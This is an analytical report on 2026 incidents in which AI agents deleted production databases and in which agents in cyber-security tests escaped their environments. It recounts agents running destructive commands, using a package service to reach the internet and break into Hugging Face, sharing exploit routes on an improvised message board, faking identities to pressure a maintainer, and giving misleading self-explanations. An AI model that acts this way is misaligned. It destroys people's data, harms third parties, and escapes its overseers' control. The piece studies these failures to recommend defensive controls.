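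Crane wants providers to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be a poor barrier, since an agent that can send a deletion request can also fill in a name. A text message to a manager's phone is much better, provided the agent can't read the manager's messages.

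### Claude Opus 5 and the wrong database, July 2026

A developer working on a hobby project, a website that compared software tools, wanted to rework some pages and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer let the agent study the code, run commands, and repair the database's structure and contents without further approval.

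About ten minutes later the data was gone. The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and had given the production database's address as that of the shadow database. The shadow database is a scratch database that older versions of Prisma erase without confirmation, which is the danger Madden described. Prisma erased the production database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of files.

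The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated files didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to do unplanned work on the site and refill the database.

The agent had no test database separate from the live site's, and the developer had waived approval. An approval prompt for this command might not have helped, since "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. Only someone who knew what Prisma does with a shadow database and recognized the address would have seen the danger. The database itself received commands to remove tables, so an approval gate there would have shown a reviewer something much easier to recognize as dangerous.

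Prisma has removed both the shadow database and the reset command from its new version. It also cites a report that another agent deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure.

The evidence for this case is thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to 28 July and lists three reports, starting with the developer's Reddit post. One of the other two places it in early August, which can't be right, because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. The technical account is plausible, since it matches how older versions of Prisma behave, but it comes from only one person.

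### A disputed deletion in Sweden, October 2026

In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats the claim and notes that nobody has reported what the agent's task was.

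According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently. Finally, TV4 announced that it had investigated and found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

Lindqvist's statement allowed for the possibility that an employee had used an AI tool, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says she did not rule AI out. The later announcement is harder to reconcile with that possibility. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treats the claim as disputed, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports TV4's denial. This shouldn't count as an established agent incident, because the claim comes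 from anonymous sources and the broadcaster denying it has a stake in the matter.

The accounts agree that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but Aftonbladet's source estimated that several hundred days of work were lost. A working backup would have saved nearly all of that work, regardless of who or what deleted the files.

### Backups in the same blast radius

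Crane argues that Railway's volume backups shouldn't be called backups, because Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Even so, a customer with cars to hand over on Saturday morning could not use them until Railway stepped in.

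A similar incident occurred in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. A coding agent was moving the project's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing what it manages. That file was out of date, and when the agent ran the command to remove everything listed in it, Terraform deleted the production database on AWS and its automated snapshots.

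A day later, AWS support restored the data from an internal snapshot. Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club describes the incident and its lasting cost in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Version control can fail in the same way. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a copy of a project, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent's clean-up script protected linked folders at the top level but not the ones nested below them. It also damaged the folder that held the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on GitHub or elsewhere. Auto mode relies on version control to undo unchecked edits, which is safe only if the agent can't delete every copy of the history.

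PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies that their providers held and their agents couldn't reach. Other customers can't count on this. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted the contents of a production database with a database command, and asked for the same help in a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the two scenarios were "very different". PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's systems, and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of deletion.

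Railway's new 48-hour delay has the same limit, since it protects against an agent that deletes the volume but not one that logs in to the database and empties the tables, which is closer to what happened at SaaStr and in the Opus 5 case. A company needs its own backup, under a credential that no agent can find, and should restore from it now and then to check that it works. Mastiff didn't learn that its backup system was broken until it needed the episodes.

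### Which control would have helped?

The table compares four controls. "Separate credentials" means that the agent had no credential for production and couldn't find one. The approval gate and the hard limit on deletion are built into the system that receives the request, such as Railway's API or the database. Independent backups are copies that the agent can't reach. Every entry is an inference from the published accounts.

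| Case | Separate credentials | Approval gate at the receiving system | Hard limit on deletion | Independent backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Would have stopped it | Probably, since Lemkin had forbidden all changes | Would have stopped it | Existed, and the data came back |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Doubtful, if the work required access to production | Probably, with a second engineer as reviewer | Would have stopped it | Little help, as the reported harm was an outage |
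| DataTalks.Club | Doubtful, since the migration probably required access to production | Probably, if the request named the live database | Would have stopped it | Only AWS had one, and recovery took a day |
| PocketOS | Would have stopped it | Probably, since a staging task gave no reason to delete a production volume | Would have stopped it | Only Railway had one, and recovery took about three days |
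| Claude Opus 5 | Would have stopped it | Probably, if the request listed the tables | Would have stopped it | Existed in part |
| Swedish television season | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Would have saved the edit |

The hard limit looks best partly because these incidents all involved deletion, which a ban on deletion prevents by definition. A ban would also block legitimate work. The migration at DataTalks.Club, for example, may well have involved removing old servers. A delay like Railway's is a reasonable compromise because the deletion still happens if nobody objects.

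The approval column has "probably" even though Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because those testers were answering a stream of routine prompts. If approval were required only for deleting a production volume, a company like PocketOS would see a few requests a year, and an unexpected one during a staging task would be hard to overlook. No experiment has measured how often people catch dangerous requests that rare, so "probably" is a guess.

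Where an approval check is placed also matters. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Neither stopped a request the agent sent directly to Railway. A check in Railway's API would have applied no matter which program sent the request.

A monetary threshold would not have triggered approval for any of the deletions, because a request to delete a volume includes no price. Pan and Hou's risk score covers deletions, but it is lower for actions that affect one record in the caller's own store. PocketOS's agent deleted a single volume in its owner's account, so the score might have let the deletion run without approval. Requiring approval for any deletion of live data, as the retailer's table does, avoids this problem.

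### How far to trust the case reports

All these cases became public because someone wanted to tell the story. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, employees leaked Amazon's, and an anonymous Reddit user complained about Opus 5. A company that restores a backup has little reason to announce it, and one whose approval gate stopped a bad deletion may not think of it as an incident. Because cases in which controls worked rarely become news, the public cases can't show how often each control works and may exaggerate how much missing controls mattered.

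The people and companies describing these incidents also have interests at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account. Railway sells hosting, Prisma sells database tools, and Amazon sells Kiro. The PocketOS case is unusually useful because both parties wrote detailed accounts that agree on the token, the request and the missing delay.

Early reports can also remain uncorrected. Techzine says PocketOS couldn't fully recover several months of data, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, but Railway later recovered the data. Adding up losses from such entries would overstate the total.

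Agents' explanations of their own actions are even weaker evidence. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had acted as it did. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model generates such explanations after the event from the text in its context, so they may sound right without identifying the cause. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data, which was easy to check. The logged command and the time it ran are better evidence.

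Some reports rely entirely on the agent's explanation of what happened. *Critical Bug Report*, a user's post on a Google forum, describes stopping a command in Google's coding tool Antigravity and finding an entire database empty. The agent said it had accidentally deleted the tables while trying to reset an administrator's password. That may be true, but without logs nobody can rule out another cause.

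*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, each linked to a source. It separates incidents that caused harm, such as Replit's deletion, from demonstrations of possible harm. In one demonstration, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on two older collections with 3,754 records between them, and its searches found 979 candidates. It kept 695 after removing 29 duplicates and 255 records that failed its checks, for instance because the system wasn't really an agent. Both collections depend on public reports, so screening can't recover incidents that companies never disclosed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tries to reproduce reported incidents, which could help separate repeatable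 failures from one-off accidents.

None of these collections records how often agents worked in production without incident. Suppose ten companies lost a live database to an agent in a year. If 10,000 companies had given agents that kind of access, the risk would be one in 1,000, and if a million had, it would be one in 100,000. Under the break-even formula, these two risks would justify very different spending on review. Hosting platforms are probably in the best position to supply the missing figure, since they can log every deletion request and count the ones customers later ask to undo.

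## Incidents in which test environments reached live systems

The agents that deleted databases mostly harmed the companies using them. In 2026, agents in test environments also broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests. Withholding credentials protects a company's own production data, but it did little to protect these organizations, because none of the agents started with a credential for the systems they entered. The organizations' safety depended on whether the test environment could connect to the internet.

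All of these cases come from tests of how well a model can attack computers. A typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information on a simulated network and tell the agent to break in and find it. Testers often switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities.

### An open connection at a contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins during tests with Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments for AI companies. Anthropic meant the test machines to have no internet access, and its prompt told the model that they had none, but a misunderstanding with Irregular about the set-up had left the connection open.

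| Model | How it reached outsiders | Who was affected | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The imaginary target company shared its name with a real website | The real company, where the agent took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public registry | 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company's scanner, which exposed that company's credentials | Considered that the attack might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was a simulation |
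| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the simulated one | One company with a poorly protected application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The prompt at first led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones, but it had no effect on which systems they could reach, just as a "staging" label on a live database does not block access to it.

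In late July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It found that six runs, or about one in 23,500, had broken into real systems. The earliest break-in dated from April and had gone unnoticed for months, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the activity either. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An automatic alert on every connection to an outside address would have been much more reliable.

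OpenAI had a similar case at the same contractor. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on 29 July that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials to operate the site. Again, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access enabled.

Much less is public about Meta's case. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed that the evaluator's misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. The Information first reported that the model also altered the company's internal environment, which Meta has not confirmed. Without a full report from Meta, outsiders can't tell how the breach was discovered or what Meta changed.

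The evidence about Google is weaker still. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that doesn't establish that a Google model attacked anyone. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* counted disclosures from three labs: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

*Addressing Recent Incidents* says the name clash occurred because Irregular's staff, who normally check invented names, missed this little-known domain. It says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also traces all the public disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

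Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several break-ins into one incident, and that an outsider can't check anything in Irregular's post. Anthropic's report is the better guide because it gives counts, dates and models.

Irregular said in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that there had been no "sandbox escape". The other accounts support this, since they indicate that the boundary was never in place. The agents therefore didn't need exceptional skill. Anthropic's models got into live systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so a less capable model might have done the same.

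### A boundary that agents broke through

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents in its cyber tests ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. Because the agents still needed to install software, OpenAI let them use an internal package service that fetched it from the internet. This left the agents one indirect path to the internet.

On 8 July, agents used flaws in the package service to send their own requests to the internet. Later that day, some looked on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for material related to their test. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials that other people had exposed online to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and a user's account at an unnamed storage service.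 Separately, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used the package service as a message board to share what they found. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. With that many agents, even a small weakness is dangerous. If a boundary stops any one agent 99.9% of the time and 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through, and it can then use the message board to share its route with the others.

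OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded the package service, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

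Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started the investigation that linked the break-in to OpenAI, which disclosed its role on 21 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined part of this account during six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, so the history of missed warnings comes mainly from the company's own report.

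### Internet access left on by design

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 isn't comparable, because it counts only successful break-ins across many different tests.

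In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so the intended victim's own review in effect served as an approval gate. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had relied on the agents to use the internet only for the task. No technical boundary failed, and the agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox protecting AISI's own systems.

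Anthropic suggests that its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope, but AISI's runs are evidence against this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not allowed to, although it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Errors in some prompts also made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents overstepped the limits even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

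### Pauses and new controls

| Organization | What it stopped | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cyber tests, on 23 July | More monitoring of test records and stricter checks on contractors |
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, the test behind the break-in, on 19 and 20 July, and all use of the research model mainly responsible, on 25 July | No package service in the affected research environment, two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, and monitoring of agents' reasoning |
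| Irregular | The affected tests | More manual review, and checks of invented names before each run |
| AISI | All related tests, on 28 July | Narrower internet access, which staff must justify, and monitoring during each run |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

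Some of the pauses extended to training. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training at Anthropic. The company wrote in its 31 August post that it halted external cyber tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. So at least one path to the internet was still open two months after the break-in.

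Irregular said in August that it had no active issues, though its audit was still under way. AISI described its new controls as work in progress.

### Restricting outward connections in an enterprise

Suppose the retailer's coding agent has an open internet connection but no production credentials. The agent can't damage the live customer table, but it could attack a supplier's website or publish a harmful package that strangers install. To protect other people as well, the retailer needs to block outgoing connections by default and allow only the destinations the work requires.

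The block should be in the network, outside the machine where the agent runs. In July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls stopped the direct attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service. The retailer should therefore include such services when it works out what the agent can reach.

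The two kinds of failure require different tests. At Irregular, a tester could have found the open connection by loading any outside web page from the test machine. The same check at OpenAI would have failed to load the page, making the environment look safe. To find OpenAI's weakness, a tester would have had to attack the package service, as the agents did. For a small retailer, using fewer such services is probably more realistic than testing each one against a skilled attacker.

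Invented names are easier to fix, because internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" and ".example" so that no real company can own them. If the retailer uses these for imaginary suppliers and customers, an agent that contacts one by mistake won't reach a stranger.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable for security tests, but enterprises can usually test an agent that processes refunds on a fake payment system.

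### From security tests to office work

Unlike a refund agent, these agents were instructed to attack something. Many also ran without the safeguards that customers get. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the prompts and software used in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test. If one run in ten would otherwise compromise such a system, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 1,000. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked its models' behavior. Both companies are describing their own products. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

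The disclosures are also less independent than their number suggests, because three AI companies had break-ins through the same contractor. After the first two disclosures, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that they didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

OpenAI's report also describes an incident much closer to office work. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything, but after a long search for another way, it tried to make the package service fetch the files. The attempt failed.

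Impossible tasks also contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. An enterprise can similarly give its agents a simple way to report a missing file or a refused permission, and have someone answer those reports promptly.
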